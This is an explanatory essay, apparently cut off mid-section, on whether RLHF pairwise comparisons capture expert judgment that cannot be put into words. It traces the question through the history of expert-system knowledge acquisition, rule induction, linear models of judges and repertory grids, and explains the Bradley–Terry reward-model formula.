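# Do Pairwise Preference Comparisons Capture Judgment That Experts Cannot Put into Words?

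## What is the articulation problem, and what does a pairwise comparison ask instead?

People who judge well often cannot state the rules or criteria they use. A physician can recognise a disease, or an editor can see that one draft is better than another, without being able to explain fully how. This is the articulation problem. Expert systems are programs that reproduce a specialist's decisions, usually from stored if-then rules. The articulation problem became a practical obstacle in the 1970s and 1980s, when computer scientists set out to build these systems and first had to get the rules from the specialists.

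Today's AI developers also need human judgment, but they often collect it by showing a person, the rater, two answers and asking which is better. They use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the AI system to produce answers that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Because the rater only has to choose, RLHF seems to avoid the articulation problem. Whether it does depends on why the earlier experts couldn't state their rules, and on how much a choice between two answers reveals about the judgment behind it.

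### Getting rules out of an expert

A knowledge engineer draws knowledge out of an expert and encodes it in a program. One of the best-documented cases is MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that gave advice on diagnosing and treating infectious diseases. Its builders described the work in *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of their account of the project. The engineer and the expert began by naming the relevant concepts and the relations among them. The builders thought this stage was the hardest because the engineer knew far less medicine than the expert, and the vocabulary an expert uses with a novice is probably not good enough for expert-level decisions.

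The expert then told the engineer which rules to add or change. The engineer edited the rule base, reran old cases to see whether anything had broken, and took any problems back to the expert. Then the expert tried the program on new cases until it went wrong, and they repeated the process. They stopped when a substantial number of cases went through without trouble.

In one example from 1974, the user typed a rule into MYCIN with four conditions: the organism is a gram-negative rod, it is anaerobic, it came from the blood, and it probably entered through the gastrointestinal tract. The rule's conclusion was that the organism is probably a bacteroides, with a certainty of 9 on a scale of 1 to 10. MYCIN printed the rule back with five conditions because its rule language treated an organism's stain (gram-negative) and shape (rod) as separate attributes, or named properties of a case.

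Experts had trouble choosing that certainty number. Some wanted to look at similar rules first, so that they could arrive at an absolute number by judging whether the new evidence was stronger or weaker than the evidence in those rules. MYCIN's builders had assumed that an expert could write each rule without examining the others, and they had to qualify that assumption.

The interviews could also work very well. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes PUFF, a program that interpreted breathing tests at a medical centre in San Francisco. Engineers from Feigenbaum's Stanford group went through 100 carefully chosen cases with a lung physiologist and, in less than 50 hours of work together, came away with 55 rules that no medical textbook recorded. On 150 further cases, the program agreed with expert diagnoses roughly 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the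 disease and on whether the severity had to match exactly or could be one degree off. Gaps and contradictions in the rules, and wrong diagnoses that followed logically from existing rules, sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated the physiologist.

PUFF is evidence against any strong version of the articulation problem. Feigenbaum thought that much expert knowledge is private, and that experts are unable, not unwilling, to share it: "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." But he also thought that a second person could uncover this knowledge by painstaking analysis while the expert worked on a large number of specific problems. On this view, the rules exist, and extracting them takes work. It probably helped that PUFF's rules could refer to the short list of measurements a breathing test produces. There is no such list for the quality of an essay or a piece of advice.

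The labour of interviewing experts made knowledge acquisition a bottleneck. Feigenbaum argued that a program's problem-solving power comes mainly from its specialist knowledge, and only secondarily from its method of inference. PUFF's engineers could reuse MYCIN's reasoning machinery by removing the rules about infectious disease, but they had to get the 55 lung rules from an expert. Every new field would need its own interviews, however good the machinery became. The point was commonplace by 1990, when Vlaanderen observed in *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Expert Systems* that most writers on the subject quoted either Feigenbaum's paper or a 1983 textbook for the statement that knowledge acquisition is the bottleneck.

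The knowledge acquisition bottleneck, the slow and incomplete transfer of expertise from specialists into expert systems, is broader than the articulation problem because experts may also be unwilling to share what they know. Vlaanderen pointed out that the early experts were members of the research team and received credit in the papers. Once companies began building expert systems to replace their specialists, at least in part, those specialists had good reason to be unhelpful. Some builders tried to avoid interviews altogether through rule induction, in which a computer derives the rules from examples of an expert's decisions. A new kind of question can help a willing expert who struggles to put their judgment into words, but it doesn't solve the problem of an expert who won't cooperate for fear of being replaced.

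### Why an expert may fail to state a rule

The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person shows in acting or deciding but cannot fully express in words. Cyclists keep their balance without knowing how they do it, and anyone can pick a friend's face out of a crowd, although any description of the face would fit millions of others. In an earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Polanyi described how the British police used a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features to help witnesses. The witness picked the closest match for each feature instead of describing it, and the police assembled a likeness from the picks. Polanyi added that the likeness could only serve as one clue among others, and that a witness may fail to recognise a photograph of a man but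 still pick him out at an identification parade.

An expert may be unable to state a rule for several reasons. The knowledge may never have been verbal. Berry (1987), as summarised by Vlaanderen, described knowledge that people build through perception and experience without ever putting it into words. Or the knowledge may have become automatic, because the expert learned it as an explicit instruction, turned it into a procedure through practice, and gradually lost the ability to report it. A rule that has become automatic may still be recorded in a textbook or a trainee's notes, but nobody has written down knowledge that was never verbal. In both cases, the expert's decisions follow a regularity that enough examples might reveal.

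There may also be no stable rule to find. Berry's distinction leaves out this possibility, but a list of interviewing problems by Gaines, also from 1987 and also in Vlaanderen's review, comes close to it. An expert's results may depend on features of the situation that the expert does not control. Some of what people learn is superstition, which neither helps nor harms their performance. Experts also sometimes state rules that do not match their own behaviour. If no stable rule lies behind the verdicts, collecting verdicts instead of rules only records shifting reactions, and a model fitted to that record will still give every case a confident-looking score.

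An interviewer cannot easily tell these situations apart, because the expert says "I can't explain it, I just know" in all of them. The interviewer can partly test for the difference by presenting the same case twice and checking whether the verdict holds, but a superstition can also produce consistent verdicts.

### From a choice to a score

In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two items and picks the better one. The rater gives no reasons and doesn't have to keep a numerical scale consistent from day to day. Lambert notes in his handbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many interfaces also let raters mark how strongly they prefer one answer, but that developers have commonly reduced the mark to a plain A or B before training. He also stresses that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the other one.

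To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give item A a score r_A and item B a score r_B. Then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose A has a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that raters will choose A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69 times in 100. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

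The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 0.69, so comparisons alone never set a zero point. A reward model can learn from them that A is better than B without learning whether either is good.

In practice, the scores are not known in advance and have to be estimated from the raters' choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the procedure that RLHF still broadly follows. The reward model is a neural network that gives each item a score. For each choice, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the two items' current scores into a predicted probability, and the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the item the rater chose. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the penalty is 0.37 if the rater chose A and 1.17 if the rater chose B. Training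 reduces the total penalty by adjusting the network to push the chosen item's score up and the rejected item's score down. The push is proportional to the probability given to the rejected item, so it is stronger for the unexpected choice of B (0.69) than for the expected choice of A (0.31).

Unlike a league table, this method scores all items with one network. Adjusting the network after one comparison therefore also changes the scores of items that resemble the pair, including items no rater has seen.

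Christiano and colleagues let raters declare a tie, which counted as half a vote for each side, or say that they could not compare the two items, which removed the pair from the data. Dropping these pairs is sensible, but it leaves the reward model with no information about which comparisons the rater could not make. The team also assumed that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. This assumption lowers the 0.69 above to 0.67 and caps every prediction at 0.95.

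Once there is a reward model, it takes the place of a hand-written measure of success. The AI system acts, the reward model scores what it did, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Raters go on comparing samples of the new behaviour, and the reward model goes on updating. The continuing supply of comparisons turned out to be important. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the start of training, a system playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it kept up the same volley endlessly. (Those comparisons came from a program that knew the true score, so human error was not to blame.)

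### The case for comparisons

Researchers had been working on learning from preferences for some years before 2017, partly because it did not require a numerical reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the rule that Fürnkranz and colleagues used in 2012: one way of behaving is preferable to another if the course of events it produces is more likely to win a comparison than to lose one. This suits situations where the good and bad features of an outcome have no common measure. But preferences can then go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so that no option is best. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a circle because it gives each option a single score, and A cannot score higher than B, B higher than C and C higher than A. If each option beats the next two times in three, the model's best fit gives all three the same score and predicts even odds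 for every comparison.

According to Christiano and colleagues, other early systems, built by Akrour and colleagues and by Wilson and colleagues, still relied on features that a programmer had coded by hand. The systems learned from preferences over whole courses of behaviour, but somebody had already decided which attributes of the behaviour could count. Wilson and colleagues also used synthetic preferences in their experiments instead of human raters.

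Christiano and colleagues dropped the hand-coded features and made the argument that later work adopted. Many tasks have goals that are hard to specify. Nobody knows how to define scrambling an egg properly in terms of a robot's sensors, and a robot trained on a simple approximation will often satisfy the formula but not the person. People could demonstrate some tasks instead, but they cannot demonstrate movements for a robot with many joints and a very inhuman body. In such cases, people can "only recognize the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it". A comparison requires only that recognition. The 2019 survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* called preferences more natural to ask of a human trainer, and Lambert gives much the same reason for using them with language models, saying that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one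 than to produce a good one.

In the experiments, raters watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds to compare each pair. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots nearly matched the performance of robots trained on the true reward across eight tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games with 5,500 comparisons, and in one of them, Qbert, the system never got past the first level. A one-legged simulated robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, although no reward function for a backflip existed. The team found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, but they reported this from experience and gave no figures.

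Christiano and colleagues wanted people without special knowledge to be able to teach the system, and most of their raters on the standard tasks were contractors unfamiliar with the system. Their argument was about things that almost anybody can recognise. Claiming that comparisons will also capture a specialist's trained judgment extends that argument, and the backflip experiment does not test the extension.

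The researchers also gave contractors a fairly exact rule for judging the one-legged robot's ordinary task, moving forward. They told contractors that the robot's "center" is the joint closest to its pointy end, that the first priority is for this joint to move to the right, and that its height breaks ties. The contractors therefore did not have to put the rule into words themselves. For the backflip, the researchers did the comparing themselves and had no reward function to copy. They still started from a goal they could name in words, although they could not have turned it into a formula.

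### Three claims in one

The statement that comparisons avoid the articulation problem therefore runs together three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others:

- The rater need not state a rule.
- Nobody else need state one either, whether in instructions to raters, in a choice of attributes, or in a rubric (a written list of criteria for scoring an answer).
- The choices fix the judgment well enough to decide new cases.

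The claim that raters don't have to state their criterion is true almost by construction, since they only click on A or B. The click can still express something other than the judgment the developer wanted. The claim that nobody else has to state the criterion can fail even when the claim about raters holds. It failed for the contractors who watched the robot move to the right, because the people who wrote their instructions had stated the criterion explicitly. Lambert describes the instructions in present-day data contracts as intricate documents full of details, corner cases and priorities, so this was not peculiar to 2017.

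The claim about new cases matters most, because a reward model is useful only for answers that no rater has compared. It is also the claim that the Bradley–Terry formula supports least. The formula relates scores to choices, but many different scorings can fit the same finite set of choices. Suppose a rater prefers the longer of two answers a hundred times, each time because it is also more accurate. A reward model that scores accuracy and one that scores length would both fit those choices, but they would rank a new pair differently if the more accurate answer were the shorter one.

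## What happened when expert systems learned from experts' decisions instead of their rules?

Decades before anyone trained a reward model, expert-system builders found that many different rules can fit the same examples. They discovered this when they moved from interviewing experts to rule induction, which derives rules from examples of experts' decisions. Rule induction appealed to them for much the same reason that comparisons appeal to people today. Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues (1986) argued in *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15* that experts are better at giving good examples of their decisions than at turning their knowledge into rules, so engineers could stop requiring them to state rules.

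The experts in these studies labelled or rated one case at a time rather than choosing between two, so the results are not direct evidence about preference data. The studies do test whether experts' judgments, given without reasons, contain information that their stated rules leave out.

### Soybean diseases

The best-known evidence came from the University of Illinois, where Ryszard Michalski and R. L. Chilausky published an experiment on soybean diseases in 1980. They built two sets of diagnostic rules. For one set, they wrote down plant pathologists' own descriptions of how they make a diagnosis. For the other, a program called AQ11 derived rules from a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed. A later account by Michalski, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, gives the results on 340 test cases:

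| | Rules from pathologists' descriptions | Rules induced from diagnosed cases |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Right diagnosis first or among the alternatives | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diagnoses per case | 2.90 | 2.64 |

Both rule sets produced nearly three diagnoses per case, so including the expert diagnosis somewhere on the list was a fairly easy test. The first diagnosis was a harder test, and on it the induced rules agreed with the expert diagnosis in about 88 more of the 340 cases. The pathologists' descriptions were therefore a poor guide to pathologists' verdicts, as the articulation problem would predict. Induced rules had also done better in a 1976 soybean trial, scoring over 99 percent against 83 percent for the expert's handwritten rules, according to Bratko and Michie's *Some comments on rule induction* (1987).

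To reach a diagnosis, the program scored how well a plant matched the rule for each disease. The pathologists' rule for powdery mildew had three main conditions (August or September, abnormal leaves, mildew on the upper leaf surface) and two supporting ones (rainfall below normal, temperature normal or higher). A plant found in August with abnormal leaves, mildew on the upper leaf surface, and normal rainfall and temperature would meet all three main conditions and one of the two supporting ones. The main conditions carried 80 percent of the weight, so the score would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Downy mildew would score 0.79 on the same plant. The program listed any disease within 0.2 of the highest score, so it would give powdery mildew as the diagnosis and downy mildew as an alternative.

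This example shows how much of the "expert's" rule came from the researchers, who assumed the 80/20 split. They also set the minimum score for a diagnosis by experiment, at 0.65 for the pathologists' rules and 0.80 for the induced ones, and chose a different formula for each set to combine alternative conditions. The pathologists' rules needed a richer format, with conditions such as "if it is September or October, the seeds should be mouldy". The researchers looked for the best settings for both sets, so the tuning doesn't obviously favour induction. But the 71.8 percent measures the pathologists' words as the researchers translated them, and another translation might have scored higher.

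The induction program also had human help. The researchers chose 41 attributes that were relevant to the diseases and that a grower could check in the field without a microscope. They also decided how finely to divide each one. Leaves, for instance, were recorded only as normal or abnormal, with further attributes for the details. According to Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, AQ11 also started with some background knowledge from experts. On their reading, the experiment compared stated knowledge plus examples with stated knowledge alone.

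Some of the stated rules may have been wrong. Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, tried to rework the results around 1990, and Bloedorn (1992) passed on her notes in *Soybean data explanation*. The pathologists' rule for rhizoctonia root rot required below-normal rainfall, but rainfall was above normal in all ten of her cases of the disease. For phyllosticta leaf spot, the pathologists' rule required normal or higher rainfall, while the induced rule required normal or lower. Edwards couldn't tell which was right, because a second data set from Michalski's group contradicted the first.

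She used a copy from a public archive, though, rather than the original data. Her copy had 35 attributes and 19 diagnostic classes, of which the 1980 paper used only 15, whereas the 1983 account lists 41 attributes and 17 diseases. It also contained records of impossible plants, including 144 that had fallen over despite having a normal stem, apparently because someone had coded a yes/no column backwards. She could not reproduce the published scores by hand even for simple rules, and she suspected the data were the reason.

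Her two suspect rules can't account for most of the gap, because their diseases make up only 20 of the 340 test cases. Failing on all 20 would explain less than a quarter of the 88-case difference, although a faulty rule can also cause errors by matching plants that have something else. But if the rainfall condition for root rot was a slip, running the rule on ten diagnosed plants and going back to the expert, as MYCIN's builders did, would have exposed it. Some of what looks like inexpressible knowledge in this experiment may therefore be ordinary, uncorrected error.

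Ben-David and Mandel ran a cleaner comparison, in which the same people supplied both the decisions and the rules. Business students gave overall grades to a hundred hypothetical lecturers, each described by four scores on criteria such as teaching method and attitude towards students. They then wrote if-then rules to match their own grading. Only 14 of the 39 students completed the rules to their satisfaction. Most finished the grading in under twenty minutes but needed more than an hour for the rules.

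The researchers trained a small neural network on 70 percent of each student's grades and used it to predict the rest. For all 14 students, the network predicted better than the student's own rules. The average squared error on the five-point scale was 0.34 for the networks and 1.36 for the rules. (The published averages are 0.319 and 1.269, apparently because the researchers divided by 15 students instead of 14.) The students were not experts, and their rules were first drafts. Ordinary linear regression, which adds up the four scores with a weight on each, also beat the written rules for 13 of the 14. So whatever these students failed to put into words was probably not very subtle, since a weighted sum captured most of it, and people seem to be bad at reporting their own weights.

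### Chess endgames and the return of the expert

Chess endgames allow a stricter test, because a computer can work out the true result of every position and check the rules against it. Ross Quinlan's 1979 program ID3 learned endgame rules as decision trees. A decision tree is a series of tests on attributes that ends in a verdict.

Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, illustrates ID3 with the decision whether to use an umbrella. The attributes are the weather (wet, dry or blustery), whether the person is sheltered, and whether the person is already soaked. The umbrella is worth using in only one of the 12 possible situations, when the weather is wet and the person is neither sheltered nor already soaked. ID3 picks the attribute that most reduces uncertainty about the decision. That uncertainty starts at 0.41 bits. Splitting the situations by weather reduces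 it to an average of 0.27 bits, because the umbrella is never worth using in dry or blustery weather. Splitting them by shelter reduces it only to 0.33. ID3 therefore puts weather at the top of the tree and repeats the calculation for the wet cases.

For a large problem, ID3 builds a tree from a small sample of cases. It then looks for cases the tree gets wrong, adds some of them to the sample and builds a new tree, and repeats this until the tree gets every case right. By 1983 Quinlan had used this method to produce rules that ran five times faster than the best ones people had written.

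However, Muggleton (1986) wrote in *Inductive Acquisition of Expert Knowledge* that the most serious problem with this approach was that, with enough examples, the resulting rules could be efficient and correct but too large and complex for experts to follow. An expert who can't follow a rule can't check or repair it.

Shapiro, working with Donald Michie's group in Edinburgh, tried to get rules that were both correct and readable. In the harder of his two endgames, White has a king and a pawn one step from promotion against Black's king and rook. With White to move, there are 209,718 legal positions, and the program has to determine whether White can win each one. The chess masters Shapiro consulted thought nobody could ever write out a complete set of rules for them.

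His solution was to have people break the problem into parts before induction began. The top-level question, whether White wins, depends on questions such as whether Black can safely delay the pawn's promotion, which in turn depends on others, such as whether Black threatens checkmate or a double attack. The team kept dividing until a programmer could code each remaining question directly. ID3 then learned a small tree for each part, using only examples of that part, and each tree served as an attribute in the level above.

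With this structure, 61 examples were enough to get every position right, whereas ID3 needed 175 without it. Shapiro also had ID3 build 66 trees from the same 61 examples without the structure. On average, they were right on 72.1 percent of positions, compared with 62 percent for always answering "White wins". He estimated that the structure supplied 84 percent of the solution's power to classify positions. He also said he would not have known how to find suitable attributes without first breaking the problem up.

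This result counts against the idea that decisions can replace explanations. The examples were easy to collect, but most of the knowledge came from the list of questions, which people had to put into words. Muggleton himself concluded that structuring the problem "now becomes the new knowledge acquisition bottleneck". Other researchers had tried to get the structure automatically by grouping similar examples, but the groupings often meant nothing to experts in the field.

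On the other hand, the examples drew out knowledge that nobody had stated at the start. The first version came from Shapiro and two students, none of them a strong player. After four weeks of work, it misjudged 1,918 positions, or 0.9 percent. Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion, then supplied batches of positions that he hoped the rules would misjudge. He exposed 23 bugs, and after six more weeks the program misjudged 15 positions. Kopec could find the program's mistakes without explaining the game from scratch, but he needed an existing program to criticise.

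### Bloomfield's objections

In *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction* (1986), Brian Bloomfield of the Open University argued against rule induction. He examined Expert-Ease, a commercial package based on ID3, and asked what an expert must still know explicitly to use it. Bratko and Michie replied in the same journal, with a declaration that Michie was a director of the company that sold the package.

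Bloomfield first questioned whether experts could choose the right examples. A random list of past decisions isn't enough because the cases have to cover the expertise, and experts who can't say what their judgment rests on may not be able to choose cases that represent it. Bratko and Michie answered that experts' ability to do this was "a regular empirical finding", and cited the soybean work. Shapiro's experience partly supports both sides. He found that experts were good at giving examples one aspect at a time, in response to the program's mistakes, but not at supplying a complete set in advance. They also mislabelled positions often enough that the errors were a major annoyance. In RLHF, raters don't have to choose examples, because the AI system generates the answers they compare. But those answers still have to cover the cases that matter, because a rater cannot correct a fault that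 never comes up in a pair.

Expert-Ease could not help an expert choose the attributes, which Bloomfield thought were perhaps the most important thing the expert supplied. He borrowed an example from John Fox, in which a program learns to diagnose patients from records that include their ages. If every patient has a different age, age alone separates the training cases perfectly, but it may be useless for diagnosing the next patient. An expert would notice that problem, but might miss an irrelevant attribute that seemed more plausible.

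Bratko and Michie replied that interviews can't produce a complete solution from inadequate attributes either, and that induction helps to expose the inadequacy. They were partly right. If two animals are both long-legged, spotted, long-necked and herbivorous, and the expert calls only one of them a giraffe, ID3 reports a clash, and the expert knows that an attribute is missing or a label is wrong. Induction programs can also discard an irrelevant attribute if they have enough cases. But as Fox pointed out, there is no clash when an irrelevant attribute happens to fit the data. Some engineers tried to draw the attributes out of experts by having them compare cases.

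Even an expert who knows that a factor matters may not know how to divide it into values, but Expert-Ease required the user to define every value of a non-numerical attribute in advance. People who later use the rules also have to assign values, and two of them may assign different values to the same unusual case. Bloomfield therefore thought that people below a certain level of expertise should use induced rules only with caution. Bratko and Michie did not address this objection.

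In his simplest demonstration, Bloomfield gave Expert-Ease ten points on a graph, each with an X value, a Y value and a label for whether it lay on the line X = Y. The points (1,1), (3,3), (6,6) and (10,10) were on the line, and the other six, such as (1,0) and (8,9), were not. The rule is obvious to a person, but Expert-Ease did not find it because each test in its trees looks at one attribute at a time, which can only divide the graph into rectangles. A rectangle that contains both (3,3) and (4,4) also contains (3,4), which is off the line. The tree classified all ten training points correctly, but it classified a new point only by which rectangle the point fell into. More examples would make the rectangles smaller but would not produce the rule.

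Bratko and Michie said that this was only the familiar fact that no rule can exceed the power of the language it is written in, and that handwritten rules have the same limit. Adding an attribute for "X equals Y" would solve the problem in one test, but a person who can name that attribute has already stated the rule. The example matters because ten correct labels did not reveal the problem.

Finally, Bloomfield asked whether an induced rule is the expert's own rule or just another way of reaching the same verdicts. Practitioners often asked experts to confirm that a rule looked plausible. He thought this was weak evidence, because experts may tell an engineer what the engineer wants to hear, and may find a rule plausible without using it.

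To a person, purple seed stain is a disease that turns soybean seeds purple. The induced rule for it, for example, has two alternative sets of conditions, and one of them doesn't include purple seeds. It requires normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, which was presumably enough to separate purple seed stain from the other diseases in the training set. If a new disease damaged the seeds without turning them purple or changing their size, and left the leaves normal, the rule would misclassify it as purple seed stain, a mistake no pathologist who looked at the seeds would make. Similarly, Shapiro's program classified two checkmate positions correctly without using the attribute for checkmate. The experts were not disturbed at first, because the answers were right, but Shapiro came to think that the program had to classify positions for the correct reasons if it was to explain its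 answers.

In his rejoinder, *More comments on rule induction*, Bloomfield complained that Bratko and Michie had answered only three of his seven concerns and had ignored the deeper ones. He had a point, but so did Bratko and Michie, who reported that induction, with an engineer and an expert working together, had often beaten interviews on speed, cost and accuracy. Muggleton describes a system of this kind that diagnosed faults in large electrical transformers, was right on more than 99 percent of 859 test cases and went into routine industrial use. Induction can therefore work despite Bloomfield's objections, but they show that it needs a field whose attributes people can define clearly. That is much easier for transformers and endgames than for the quality of an essay.

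### Models that outdo the judge

Psychologists had meanwhile been fitting much simpler models to people's judgments, and had found that a model could be more accurate than the person whose judgments it was fitted to.

The classic case is Lewis Goldberg's *Man versus Model of Man* (1970). Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used 11 personality-test scores per patient to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each psychologist's ratings, then compared the ratings and the models with the patients' actual diagnoses. The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the models averaged 0.31. Robyn Dawes found the same pattern in graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of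 the students, and a linear model of the committee's ratings correlated 0.25.

The models learned only from the judges' ratings, yet on average they outperformed the judges. The usual explanation is that a judge's rating combines a fairly steady policy for weighing the evidence with variation from tiredness, distraction or mood. Fitting a model to many ratings keeps the policy and removes much of the variation. It also removes any real insight about a particular patient that the weighted sum can't express. For the models to do better, the judges must have lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained through such insight.

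Dawes and Bernard Corrigan cast doubt on the idea that the models had captured the clinicians' tacit knowledge and cleaned it up in *Linear Models in Decision Making* (1974). They replaced the fitted weights with random ones, keeping only the direction of each score's effect, and the average correlation in Goldberg's data was 0.30. With equal weights it was 0.34, better than the models of the clinicians. The relative weights each clinician had given the scores added almost nothing. The useful knowledge was which scores to look at and the direction of each one's effect, and a clinician could probably have stated that in an interview.

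Learning from decisions also limits accuracy in a way that learning from outcomes doesn't. A weighted sum fitted directly to the patients' diagnoses reached 0.46. Some of the successes of rule induction also came from learning from outcomes. In their 1986 paper on AQ15, Michalski and colleagues induced rules for predicting whether breast cancer would return, using the records of 286 patients whose condition five years after surgery was known. The best version was right for 68 percent of the test patients, while five specialists averaged 64 percent. For locating a primary tumour, the best version scored 41 percent, against 42 percent for four cancer specialists and 32 percent for four general internists. These rules came from patients' outcomes, so they don't show that doctors' verdicts contain more than doctors can state. Developers who train a reward model on preferences usually have verdicts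 but no outcomes to learn from.

The averaging effect should apply to preferences too. A reward model that learns from many choices can average out some of the raters' random errors and so be more consistent than any of them. It will keep the errors that raters make consistently, such as favoring longer answers.

The analogy to modern reward models is weakest in where the attributes come from. People chose the 11 scores in Goldberg's models and the few dozen attributes in the soybean program. A reward model takes in the whole text of an answer and forms its own internal features, so nobody has to name the attributes in advance. That removes the requirement Bloomfield worried about most, but it also leaves experts without a list where they could find and remove an attribute such as the patient's age.

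## What did knowledge engineers get when they asked experts to compare cases?

Rule induction left the choice of attributes to the expert, as Bloomfield had complained, and experts often could not list the attributes when asked. Several groups in the 1980s tried to get around this problem by putting two or three cases or concepts side by side and asking the expert about those, rather than about what matters in general.

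In a 1987 review of ways to extract expertise, Judith Olson and Henry Rueter divided the methods into direct and indirect ones. With a direct method, such as an interview, the engineer asks experts to report what they know and assumes they can. With an indirect method, the engineer collects some other response, such as a rating of how alike two things are, and infers the knowledge from the pattern of responses. RLHF is an indirect method. The comparison methods of the 1980s required experts to say anything from almost nothing to quite a lot, so they give some idea of how far an engineer could get without the expert's words.

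### The repertory grid

The oldest of these methods came from psychotherapy. The clinical psychologist George Kelly held that people make sense of events and anticipate them through two-sided distinctions, which he called constructs. In 1955 he published the repertory grid, a way of finding out which constructs a person uses. A patient named real people who fitted roles such as mother, best friend or rejected teacher, and then compared them. *Knowledge acquisition tools based on personal construct psychology* (Gaines and Shaw, 1993) explains that Kelly used comparisons of familiar examples to get past the patient's defences.

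Gaines and Shaw suggested in 1980 that the grid could also help build expert systems. John Boose of Boeing independently built a program called ETS that interviewed experts in this way. In 1984 he reported success with a wide range of industrial systems.

Shaw and Gaines (1987), in *KITTEN*, illustrate the procedure with seven books on artificial intelligence. The expert first chooses the items to compare, usually six to twelve of them, all familiar. The program then shows three and asks in what way two are alike and different from the third. Given the *Handbook of AI*, *AI Applications for Business* and Winston's *AI*, the expert might answer that the first two are multi-authored and the third is single-authored. Those two descriptions become the ends of a scale, and the expert rates all seven books on it from 1 to 5. Then the program shows another three books and asks for another difference.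 After three rounds, the grid looks like this:

| | Multi-authored (1) to single-authored (5) | Theoretical (1) to building systems (5) | Fun to read (1) to hard work (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Handbook of AI* | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Winston's *AI* | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| *AI Applications for Business* | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Winston and Horn's *Lisp* | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| *Knowledge-Based Systems in AI* | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| *Logic Programming* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
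| *Building Expert Systems* | 1 | 5 | 5 |

A computer can look for rules in such a grid. All four books that score 1 or 2 for fun also score 1 or 2 for multiple authorship, so a program might propose that fun books have several authors. (The reverse rule fails, because *Building Expert Systems* has several authors and is hard work.) With only seven books, the pattern is probably a coincidence. Shaw's programs analysed the grid during the session and showed the expert the results, so the expert could spot a false pattern before it became a rule.

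The grid also shows where the expert hasn't yet said enough. The *Handbook of AI* and *Logic Programming* differ by a single point on one scale. If the expert considers them very different books, the grid is missing the difference that matters, and analyzing these 21 numbers won't reveal it.

So the expert must put a difference into words in every round, and can't just point to Winston's *AI* as the odd one out. The comparison makes this easier, because the expert has three particular books to think about and needs only one difference at a time. Gaines and Shaw thought that supplying critical cases is often easier for experts, and more accurate, than trying to lay out the concepts of their field.

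The ratings can also reflect a distinction that the expert's labels describe wrongly. When the scale had only two points, the expert in the example rated Winston and Horn's *Lisp* "single-authored" and Davis and Lenat's *Knowledge-Based Systems in AI* "multi-authored", although each book has two authors. The expert was apparently distinguishing books that were one concerted effort from books that dealt with more than one topic. Shaw and Gaines accepted the labels because they regarded a label as a memory aid for the person who made it. But an engineer who took the labels literally and counted the authors would have filled in the column wrongly, and so would anyone who later used a rule that mentioned it.

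Boose thought the method worked better for diagnosis and classification than for design and planning, and that it had trouble with deep causal knowledge and strategy. He added a tool to ETS that followed up the expert's distinctions with "why" and "how" questions, which made the program more like an ordinary interview.

### Rating how close two concepts are

Other researchers tried to do without the expert's words. Cooke and McDonald argued in *A formal methodology for acquiring and representing expert knowledge* (1986) that interviews and analysis of what experts say while they work were "inadequate for eliciting tacit knowledge" and might even introduce errors. They proposed techniques from cognitive psychology instead. In one of these, psychological scaling, the expert rates how closely related each pair of concepts is, without giving reasons. An algorithm then searches for a structure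 that would account for the ratings.

The best test of whether such ratings contain expertise came from the US Air Force. In *Cognitive Organization as a Function of Flying Experience*, Schvaneveldt, Breen and colleagues (1984) collected ratings of 30 concepts from air-to-air combat, such as airspeed, guns and lag pursuit. The raters were seven instructor pilots, who averaged about 2,600 flying hours, nine Air National Guard pilots, who averaged about 6,100, and 17 recent graduates of basic pilot training, who averaged 200. Each pilot rated all 435 possible pairs from 0 to 9, which took 30 to 45 minutes. The researchers told the pilots to give general impressions and not to ponder.

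Individual pilots' ratings did not agree closely. The average correlation was 0.42 between two instructors and 0.20 between an instructor and a trainee. The researchers then used two algorithms to look for structure in each pilot's ratings.

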